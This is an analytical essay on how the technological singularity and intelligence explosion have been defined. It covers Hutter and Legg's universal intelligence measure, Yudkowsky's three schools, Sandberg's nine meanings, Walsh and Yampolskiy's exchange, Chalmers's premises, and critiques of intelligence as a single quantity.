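More computing does not have to mean more intelligence. Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly. He imagines a society of software minds, whom he calls insiders, living inside a growing computer while ordinary people watch from outside.

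If the extra computing speeds up the whole simulated world evenly, the insiders think faster, but everything around them happens faster too. They notice no change unless they look out at the real world, which seems to slow down. If computing grew hyperbolically, the insiders would live through an endless future in a finite time outside, without becoming any more intelligent.

The extra computing could instead support more minds. Each insider would then have the same resources as before, so individual intelligence would stay bounded. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality.

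Speeding up the minds but not their surroundings is more promising. The minds would have longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, although there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a given amount of information.

What outsiders would see depends on how the computing power grows. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes more and more efficient until it is computronium. Outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind until the events became too fast for their instruments to record. They could then measure only bulk properties such as heat. The insiders' data might also look like random noise, because a perfectly compressed message has no pattern. In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter without becoming more efficient, and outsiders would mainly be concerned with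 avoiding the expansion.

Hutter concludes that perhaps nobody, inside or outside, would witness an intelligence explosion, and asks in what sense one would then have happened.

He probably underestimates the outsiders. They could give the insiders a hard problem whose answer is easy to check. For example, anyone with a computer can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found. If the insiders kept solving problems that nobody outside could solve, that would be evidence of great ability, however strange the rest of their world looked. The outsiders could also limit the number of computing steps, to test whether the insiders were cleverer or had just had more time. These tests work only for problems with checkable answers and only while the insiders cooperate, but they show that outsiders might be able to detect an intelligence explosion.

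### A measure with a maximum

Hutter thought that to make progress on the question, people would have to clarify what intelligence is. He relied on a measure that he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying some 70 definitions, they settled on an informal one of their own, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

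Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1;
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

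The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations.

Here is how it would work if there were only three environments, with a made-up length for chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of a chess program | Reward of a generalist |
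|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very simple pattern | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A simple pattern | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.6 |

The generalist scores 0.226 and the chess program 0.001, even though the chess program plays perfectly. A real description of chess would be much longer, so chess would have a much smaller weight. This is why Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a simple program that can learn a little about almost anything.

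The weights add up to no more than 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Infinite intelligence is therefore impossible on this measure, regardless of the hardware.

An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest score. It considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Hutter thinks competition for resources might push software minds towards AIXI, and suggests we might identify an intelligence singularity with a society of AIXIs. But real machines could only approach that state, never reach it. The greatest intelligence that physics allows must therefore score below AIXI, and nobody knows by how much.

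Hutter noticed that a change of scale can restore the infinity, as in Ord's example of the machine that stops making mistakes. On a scale where perfect chess scores 1, a steadily improving program reaches 1. If we rate it by 1/(1 − I), where I is its score on the first scale, the rating becomes infinite at the same moment. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to a program's score makes it only slightly more intelligent.

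Hutter still doesn't think that a maximum rules out an intelligence explosion. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead could decide which ones survive. There may also be a lot of room between people and the maximum, since Hutter doubts that people are already close to it, though he says he cannot rule it out. In 2007 he and Legg wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Superintelligence has to be far above the human level, but nobody knows where that level is on this measure.

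The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translation program, which makes little difference to long descriptions. But each bit halves a weight, so a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 10³⁰. In "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make even AIXI behave very badly, and concluded that scores on the measure are entirely subjective. The greatest possible intelligence is therefore defined only relative to a choice of language, which the laws of physics do not determine.

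The measure does not depend on how fast the agent is. The agent and the environment take turns, so a program that spends a billion years on each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter considered it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limited computing resources in a definition of intelligence. They argued that if such limits are a fact of nature, every real agent already has them, and that if somebody found a way around them, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent.

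The AI researcher Pei Wang took the opposite view. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), he defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, more computing power does not in itself make a machine more intelligent, even at Lloyd's limit.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter had defended using such a definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. A random sequence is one without any pattern, and nobody can check for every possible pattern. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a certain list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argued that it is better to define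 the ideal and accept imperfect tests.

This is a good defence of the measure as a definition. But it does not help anyone show that a machine has reached the maximum, because they cannot calculate either the machine's score or the highest score that physics allows.

### Lower ceilings

Even if we know a firm limit on operations per second, we know little about what those operations can achieve. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and the ultimate laptop could not play it any better. Perfect chess requires searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a computer that could do this for chess, but probably not for Go.

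For most problems, the result depends on the program. Suppose a B200 has to find the right combination of 60 yes-or-no choices by trying every one. If each trial took one operation, it would finish in about four minutes. In the same time, a computer 10³⁵ times faster could handle only 176 choices, because each extra choice doubles the work. A better program might solve the same kind of problem with a million choices by avoiding the search. Whether such a program exists is a mathematical question, and knowing the physical limit on computing speed doesn't help answer it.

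Some limits would remain even with the best possible program. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, points out that in chaotic systems such as the weather, the precision of the data needed for a reliable forecast grows exponentially with the forecast's length. If small errors doubled every two days, instruments 10³⁵ times more precise would extend the forecast by 232 days. A perfect reasoner also couldn't recover facts about past events that left no trace, and would have to run experiments to settle some questions about causes. These limits don't imply that machines must stay near the human level, and Raye thinks that better use of existing computers could produce absurd amounts of new knowledge.

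Self-improvement might also stop long before it reaches any of these limits. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, and the last column of the table gives what might raise each one.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose an unfair game | Nothing |
| Available resources | The solar system has only one star | Travel to other stars |
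| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | A different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing | A different kind of program |
| Training data | Existing data leave out much that people know but cannot put into words | New data |
| The starting system | The first AI may have flaws that its successors inherit | A fresh start |

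The second ceiling would rise very slowly. If a civilisation spreads at a constant speed, the volume of space it reaches grows as the cube of the time. After expanding for a thousand years, it would need another 260 to double its territory, even at the speed of light, so doublings every two years would have ended long before.

Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would run all the way to the first ceiling, and then reason as if the resulting machine were omniscient or perfectly rational. If it stopped lower down, those conclusions could be wrong, and two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels. (He also expects a minimum generation time to slow the growth before any ceiling stops it.)

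An observer might not be able to tell which limit had stopped progress, because the machines' scores would level off either way. Engineers can use Lloyd's formula to calculate how much a computer can still improve, but they have no such formula for intelligence. They could mistake the limit of neural networks for the limit of intelligence until somebody invented something better. The prediction that machines will eventually reach the maximum is also impossible to refute, because it has no deadline.

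## 2007 to 2016: sorting the meanings

By 2007 "the Singularity" could mean Kurzweil's curve, Vinge's limit on prediction or Good's machines that design better machines. Two people could agree that it was coming but expect quite different things. Over the next ten years several writers tried to separate the meanings, and others stopped using the word.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, disliked seeing ideas about the singularity mashed into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) separated them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

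The school of accelerating change, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies such as AI will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. In this view, once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The school's strong claim is that this future is also absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can predict a mind more intelligent than their own.

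Yudkowsky put himself and Good in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and machines reach superintelligence before they meet any physical limit. The threshold is an average of exactly one. At 1.1, each round would bring more improvements than the last. At 0.9, the first improvement would lead to about nine more in total before the process died out. But counting improvements "of similar size" requires a measure of intelligence, and Yudkowsky didn't supply one.

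The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. That person contradicts the event-horizon school, which says nobody can make such a prediction. They also assume that progress will continue at the same pace after machines take over the research, whereas the intelligence-explosion school expects it to become far faster.

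The event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. "Machines will rapidly reach superintelligence" is a prediction about the supposedly unpredictable period. This conflict is easier to resolve. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can predict its moves without playing at its level, but a much weaker player can still predict that it will win.

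The other conflicts depend on dates. A forecast of when the first human-level machine will arrive contradicts neither of the other schools, because people will do the research until then. Kurzweil's 2045 date is more likely to conflict with them, because by his own figures each year's new computers will match all human brains combined from the early 2030s. He could reply that his equations already include the help computers give engineers, but he fitted them to a century in which people did nearly all the work.

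The three schools became a standard way to explain the word, and the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, still uses them in its entry on the Singularity. They sort claims better than people, because one person can fit more than one school. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, placed Vinge equally in the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools. Vinge's notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), begin with creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension" rather than a limit on prediction.

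Yudkowsky also complained about definitions that come without an argument. The Extropians had once defined the Singularity as the inflexion point, when technology develops at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked what made this moment interesting apart from the definition. His question is fair, but it concerns the idea's importance, not its precision. The definition is more exact than most versions of the Singularity. On the earlier S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, for example, growth is fastest at exactly 500, when t is about 6.9.

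### Nine meanings and eighteen models

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a longer list. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
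- C. Intelligence explosion: more intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- D. Superintelligence: minds more intelligent than people emerge.
- E. Prediction horizon: people can no longer foresee the future, because of rapid change or superhuman minds.
- F. Phase transition: new forms of organisation take over, for example when AIs succeed humanity.
- G. Complexity disaster: a more connected world brings larger payoffs but less stability, and ends in a crisis.
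- H. Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down.
- I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date.

Sandberg doubted that many people believed in the last of these. He regretted that the name had led people to assume it meant a mathematical singularity and to dismiss the other eight meanings as unphysical. Each meaning also has variants. The change could happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and could take hours or centuries.

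He then went through thirteen models, which differ in what they treat as the variable.

| Model | What changes in it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear takeover | Machine intelligence, against a fixed human level | Steady growth that passes people |
| Logistic growth | Knowledge | Levels off at a ceiling |
| Metasystem transition | Nothing numerical | Separate systems come under a new level of control |
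| Accelerated metasystem transition | Population and technology | Blow-up |
| Input-output economics | Output of each industry | Exponential growth |
| Endogenous growth, in which the economy produces its own technology | Knowledge, sometimes with capital and population | Blow-up if returns increase |
| Population and technology | Population, technology and natural resources | Depends on which limit comes first |
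| Kurzweil's law | Computing power and knowledge | Faster than exponential, but finite |
| Vinge and Moravec | Knowledge | Blow-up in most versions |
| Solomonoff | The computer-science community | Blow-up |
| Hamacher's market model | Prices and quantities | Can become chaotic, which limits forecasts |
| City growth | The size of a city | Repeated crises, ever closer together |
| Hanson's economics | Investment and the cost of machine labour | Much faster economic growth |

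Linear takeover is the most surprising of these because machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, starting from a very low level. People barely notice differences between machines far less intelligent than they are, so they see little progress until machines cross the narrow range of human ability, which looks like a sudden jump.

The city model gives the complexity disaster a definite form. Large cities create more wealth and innovation per person than small ones. A city spends its resources on upkeep and expansion, and because of these increasing returns, its size would become infinite in a finite time if growth continued unchecked. Before that happens, the city runs short of resources and has to innovate or shrink. Each innovation delays the next crisis, but by less as the city gets bigger. If output grows as size to the power of 1.2, a city ten times larger has about 63 per cent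 as long before the next crisis.

Sandberg also reviewed five groups of attempts to fit curves to historical data, such as world population, economic output and the dates of great inventions. In one of them, Gerald Hawkins applied an exact formula to a vague subject. He fitted five "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thought, with a series in which each gap is a quarter of the gap before. The series puts the next mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and infinitely many more before 2054. The first of those dates has passed, but without a rule for recognising a mindstep, nobody can say whether the prediction came true. Kevin Kelly's definition in Danaylov's collection has a similar problem. It places the Singularity at the point where the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years, but there is no unit for measuring change.

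Sandberg labelled each of the eighteen models and data sets with the meanings it bears on. Accelerating change appears in fourteen of them. The intelligence explosion appears in none, though it most worried the people around him. He called the lack of such models perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the subject. Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations come close, but they describe machines becoming cheaper, faster or more numerous, and neither includes a variable for how intelligent a machine is.

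### Three elements

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist in Britain, invited believers and critics to answer each other. In a call for conference papers, Eden (2010) asked what exactly the Singularity hypothesis claimed, whether evidence could refute it, what was supposed to be accelerating, and whether "singularity" was an appropriate term. The book that followed, *Singularity Hypotheses*, printed most of its essays with a critic's rebuttal. In the editors' overview, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) still defined the Singularity broadly, as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization" before the middle of the century. The deadline makes the hypothesis easier to refute, but it seems odd as part of the meaning, because if the same upheaval came in 2060, most people would say that the Singularity had come late.

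In 2016 Eden reported the lessons of this work for the Sapience Project, a think tank in London. He found that writers disagreed about whether the Singularity was an event or a period, whether it would happen to machines or to people, and whether there had been others before it. But he concluded that every careful account of a Singularity by mid-century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

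A strict definition gives conditions that every case meets and nothing else does. Many useful words have no such definition. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of games, which share no single feature but resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Eden's three elements could strictly define the Singularity, or they could only describe a family resemblance of this kind.

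Eden reads the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson as accepting superintelligence and acceleration but rejecting discontinuity. Chaisson's *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012) measures complexity by the rate at which energy flows through each kilogram of a system. His figures come to about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a brain, 50 for human society and 2,700 for a jumbo jet. They rise ever more steeply over 14 billion years when plotted against the date each kind of system appeared. He concludes that a technological singularity "is indeed near", but uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, including the first stars and the first living things. He calls the coming one "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities".

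Eden's summary doesn't quite fit this chapter. What Chaisson denies is that the next break will be unique or especially important, and he describes many breaks. His acceptance of superintelligence is doubtful too. He expects systems more complex than people, but warns that his measure does not necessarily track intelligence. It rates a laptop at 28 watts per kilogram, well above a brain and slightly below the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s. Modis objected in his rebuttal that nobody would believe cycling to be ten times as complex as playing the violin. (Chaisson's figures actually make it four times, which is hardly more believable.)

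Chaisson, however we classify him, uses "singularity" for something ordinary in cosmic history. Other accounts lack other elements. A linear takeover involves superintelligence without acceleration. Kurzweil's curve passes smoothly through 2045, and only people who cannot keep up would experience a break. Vinge had treated very rapid progress as a likely side effect of superintelligence. A later definition by Transpolitica mentions a radical discontinuity and machines more intelligent than people, but not acceleration. Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence look like typical features of a family of related meanings.

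Eden could insist that anything without all three elements is not a real Singularity. That would be a legitimate way to make the word more precise, but the elements themselves would also have to be precise. Eden allows the acceleration to be in intelligence, computing per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy, and the discontinuity to last a few hours or several decades. He describes superintelligence as the level at which IQ scores become meaningless. This is a low threshold, because IQ compares people with other people. On the usual scale, a score of 195 corresponds to about one person in eight billion, so scores stop being meaningful just above the most intelligent person alive. A machine could pass that point without being "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than anyone.

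Eden more usefully divides the Singularity into two scenarios, one in which artificial intelligence becomes superintelligent and one in which people do, by merging with technology. Two people using the word for different scenarios could watch the same events, give opposite answers about whether the Singularity had happened, and both be right. But Eden also links machine superintelligence with catastrophe and enhanced humanity with the end of disease and ageing. A definition should leave out whether the event is good or bad, because otherwise people who agree about what happened will still disagree about whether it counts as the Singularity.

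### Walsh's definition and Yampolskiy's reply

Walsh's 2016 working definition is narrower than Eden's. He defined the Singularity as the moment when people build a machine that can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and when its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and quickly exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. This clearly excludes a case in which machines become superhuman but people still have to make each improvement "painfully ourselves", as Walsh put it.

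The weak points of Walsh's definition are "exponentially" and "quickly". Walsh knew that the choice of scale can turn exponential growth into a straight line, so he assumed that some "appropriate and reasonable" scale exists, but he didn't say which. Exponential growth can also be slow. Intelligence that doubled every year would grow a hundredfold in under seven years, while intelligence that doubled every decade would take 66. Only the word "quickly" distinguishes these cases, and Walsh didn't specify how quickly. He had complained that most proponents don't describe a mathematical singularity, but his own definition doesn't describe one either.

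The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published much the same objections to the Singularity as Walsh, but thought it more likely to happen. His reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), is partly about what the words mean. He counts a machine as recursively self-improving only if it becomes better at improving itself, by inventing a better kind of memory or, more likely, better algorithms. Buying more memory would not be enough. This restriction is helpful because any program runs faster on a bigger computer.

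Walsh thought one of the strongest objections was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence is by definition superior to people in every field, including AI research. The answer works, but it means that a machine that outdid people at everything except AI research would no longer count as superintelligent. Walsh's doubt then becomes about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine. Yampolskiy granted that the definition can't guarantee that there is any further intelligence to gain.

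Walsh and Yampolskiy also differ on speed. Walsh, borrowing Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog, argued that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. Yampolskiy pointed out that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. Both can be right because they use different measures of intelligence.

Walsh gave a series of shrinking gains whose total never reaches 2. Yampolskiy countered with 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, whose terms also shrink but whose total grows without limit. Diminishing returns therefore do not imply a ceiling, though they may still rule out an explosion. If each term were the gain from one round of self-improvement, the total would take more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10 and about 272 million to reach 20. Unless the rounds became drastically shorter, nobody would call that runaway growth, and it would not satisfy Walsh's definition.

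### The meanings against the requirements

The table below compares Sandberg's nine meanings and Walsh's definition against the five things a testable definition has to state. Where a meaning has several versions, the table uses the most precise one.

| Meaning | Quantity or event | Measure | Threshold | Range of validity | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Computing per dollar | Yes | A billion times all human brains, chosen without a clear reason | Up to the physical limits | Doubling times that lengthen |
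| B. Self-improving technology | Technology in general | None | None; arguably true since the first tools | Not stated | Unclear |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Machine intelligence | None agreed | Far above people | Up to an unknown ceiling | Successors that hardly improve |
| D. Superintelligence | Arrival of such a mind | Only field by field | "Far above", which is vague | As far as people can set the tests | A broad range of fields in which people stay ahead |
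| E. Prediction horizon | Accuracy of forecasts | Scores on settled questions | Somebody must choose one | The forecasters named | Scores that hold up |
| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation | None agreed | None | Not stated | Unclear |
| G. Complexity disaster | Size of a city or economy | Yes | A crisis by a calculated date | Until resources run out | Growth past that date without innovation |
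| H. Inflexion point | Rate of growth | Yes, for a chosen technology | The peak rate | One S-curve | A rate that keeps rising |
| I. Infinite progress | Any growing quantity | Varies | Infinity | Must end before the date | Any finite value on the date |
| Walsh | A self-redesigning machine | Assumed, not named | Exponential growth to orders of magnitude above people | Not stated | Superhuman machines that people must still improve |

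The inflexion point does best, but it is also the version that Yudkowsky found pointless, and people can recognise it only some time afterwards. David LePoire, who fitted S-curves to the history of physics, put the midpoint at 1925. If he was right, physics has already passed its Singularity by this definition, and hardly anyone noticed. The complexity disaster also does well, but it is about crises in growing cities and economies and requires no intelligent machines.

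The definitions that concern intelligence mainly lack a way to measure it. This is a more specific fault than the charge that the Singularity is meaningless, and renaming the Singularity does not correct it.

### Dropping the word

Some people did choose a different name, but the best-known case is weaker evidence of lost faith in the concept than it looks. In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The reason MIRI (2013) gave was commercial. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. Its mission stayed the same. Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, so it counted the new name's vagueness as an advantage and was not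 seeking a more precise term.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Singularity institute is now machine intelligence*, welcomed the institute's new name because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning". Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had already used "intelligence explosion" instead in an essay with Anna Salamon for Eden's book. Muehlhauser (2012) explained that people associated "singularity" with several claims the essay would not defend, including that Moore's law would continue, that progress in hardware determines progress in software, and that technological trends are exponential.

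In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the fullest reasons for avoiding the word "singularity". He objected that people had used it confusedly, in "many disparate senses", and that it had acquired techno-utopian connotations. Most of its senses were irrelevant to his argument, so he expected to be clearer without it.

He was right that the replacements remove much of the ambiguity. "Intelligence explosion" names a process, and using the term doesn't commit anyone to Kurzweil's curve, a date or an unpredictable future. "Superintelligence" names a kind of mind, which might arrive slowly or suddenly. Speed becomes a separate question, and people who disagree about it are disagreeing about a length of time. Bostrom asked how long the "takeoff" from human-level to superintelligent machines would last, and distinguished a slow takeoff of decades or centuries from a moderate one of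 months or years and a fast one of days or less.

But a length of time needs a beginning and an end, and both are vague. Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov quotes, requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It doesn't specify how much smarter, or how many fields a machine may fail in. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, remarked in *Machine learning futures 6* (2016) that the 2014 book offered no definition of intelligence. The process also had no agreed mathematics yet. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky quoted Sandberg's complaint about the lack of models and agreed that nobody had formally modelled intelligent agents that produce more intelligent ones.

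## 2010 to 2024: can intelligence be the quantity that explodes?

"Intelligence explosion" is a clearer name than "the Singularity" only if one machine can have more intelligence than another, and its successors can have more still. Academic philosophers mostly ignored the question of whether intelligence works this way until 2010, when David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, restated Good's few lines as numbered premises.

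### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, noted that some people used the word loosely, for ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and others very strictly, for speed and intelligence going to infinity. He adopted what he took to be the core sense, Good's process of machines designing better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He then defined three levels of machine:

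- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument runs as follows, provided that nothing Chalmers calls a "defeater" gets in the way:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
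4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers mostly avoids making his claim trivial by defining defeaters narrowly. If a defeater were anything that prevents an intelligence explosion, he would be claiming only that one will happen unless something prevents it. Under his definition, premise 3 would be false if AI+ had existed for a century without a war, a ban or a loss of interest, and AI++ had still not appeared. But he concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the machines never had the ability. Someone determined to save the premise could always blame a shortage of electricity, unless they had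 listed the defeaters in advance.

Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak, because ordinary trends such as rising IQ scores would eventually satisfy it. Chalmers's reply depends on the conclusion's deadlines. A rise of three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, which he said might produce AI+ but not AI++.

Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that people will be able to simulate a brain. Premise 2 depends on whether the method that produces AI is extendible, meaning easy to improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of a brain is still only as intelligent as that brain. Machine learning probably is extendible.

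Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers could build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Chalmers recognised that the gains might instead shrink from one generation to the next, as in Walsh's series that never reaches 2.

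The AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote one of the 26 commentaries on the paper, objected that shrinking gains like these approach a limit. Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument counts a machine as the next in the series only if it beats its predecessor by a fixed minimum. This answers the mathematical objection, but it leaves doubt about whether such a machine will exist.

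A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much Good's argument depends on proportionality by applying the same form of argument to teaching. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and the argument concludes that a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the brain's capacity limits what any pupil can learn. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different.

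"Ten per cent more intelligent" also needs a scale on which percentages are meaningful, and IQ scores don't provide one. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, but this leaves the choice of measure fairly open.

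### Leaving intelligence out

Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. Let G be any ability that we can compare between systems, such as skill at programming. Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can give to something it builds. And let H be an ability that we care about, such as scientific reasoning. The argument then needs three assumptions:

1. People can build a system with more G than they have.
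2. If one system has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same proportion.
3. H passes any level we name once G is high enough.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110, so their G′ is 110. That system has 10 per cent more G than people do. By the second assumption, its G′ is at least 10 per cent higher than theirs, so it can build a system with a G of 121. After 49 generations, G is more than a hundred times the human level. By the third assumption, H will also pass any level if the series goes on long enough.

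This improves the argument because people test programming skill every day, so somebody who thinks "intelligence" is a hopeless word can no longer dismiss the argument on that ground. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had complained that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter.

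The third assumption, however, doesn't guarantee that H will grow quickly or without limit. Suppose H starts at 1 and rises by one point each time G grows tenfold. That satisfies the assumption, but if G grows by 10 per cent a generation, H would take almost 2,400 generations to grow a hundredfold. And if H has a maximum, like the share of questions that a machine gets right, it can't pass every level. Chalmers requires the assumptions to hold only until H is superhuman, which helps if the maximum is high enough. The timing needs a separate argument, and Chalmers's is that the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains.

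Hutter considered this a clever way of avoiding a definition of intelligence and mostly agreed with it, but he objected that it leaves open what a society of such machines would be like and what an explosion would mean to outsiders who saw only noise. If G rises inside a computer and no ability that outsiders can measure rises with it, they have no grounds for announcing an explosion. A testable definition therefore has to name an H that they can measure.

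Chalmers was more optimistic that people would notice an explosion. He thought that one which spread outwards would at least interact briefly with outsiders, and that those inside could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up. To distinguish speed from intelligence, he suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which counts as an increase in intelligence.

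His use of the term shows why the stipulation has to come first. In 2010 he assumed that a mind that merely runs faster is not more intelligent. In his reply, he imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and called it "very close to AI++". Under the 2010 assumption, that being might be no more intelligent than the geniuses.

### One scale or many?

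Several critics deny that intelligence is one quantity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the ethics of AI, the philosopher Vincent Müller complains that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to place all intelligent agents on a single dimension. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, gives the example of squirrels, which outdo people at one kind of thinking because they remember where they buried thousands of nuts. Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, thinks Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counts Prinz among the philosophers who doubt that general intelligence is a cogent concept.

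Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop the objection furthest. They accept a definition much like Legg and Hutter's, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. But they see no principled way to list all the goals and environments, give each a weight and add up the results. One formula might give a machine a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one a very different score.

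When two machines have different strengths, which one is more intelligent can depend on how somebody chooses to weight the subjects. For example, machine A might score 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, while machine B scores 50 and 60. If the subjects count equally, A averages 60 and B 55. If vision counts double, A averages 50 and B about 57.

Among people, the choice matters less because someone who is good at one kind of mental test is usually above average at others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. But Chalmers noted that these correlations need not hold among machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody thinks that this alone makes them generally intelligent. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Such a machine has no clear place on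 the scale from AI to AI+, and might never resemble an average human at any stage.

They conclude that without a linear ordering, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially. This is correct, but machines can still be ranked when one is better than the others at everything. A machine C that scores 95 in mathematics and 70 in vision beats both A and B whatever the weights. If each machine in a series improved on the last at everything, everyone would agree on their order but disagree about how much more intelligent each was than the one before. The weights therefore affect the rate of growth. They also affect the threshold, because "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" is a distance.

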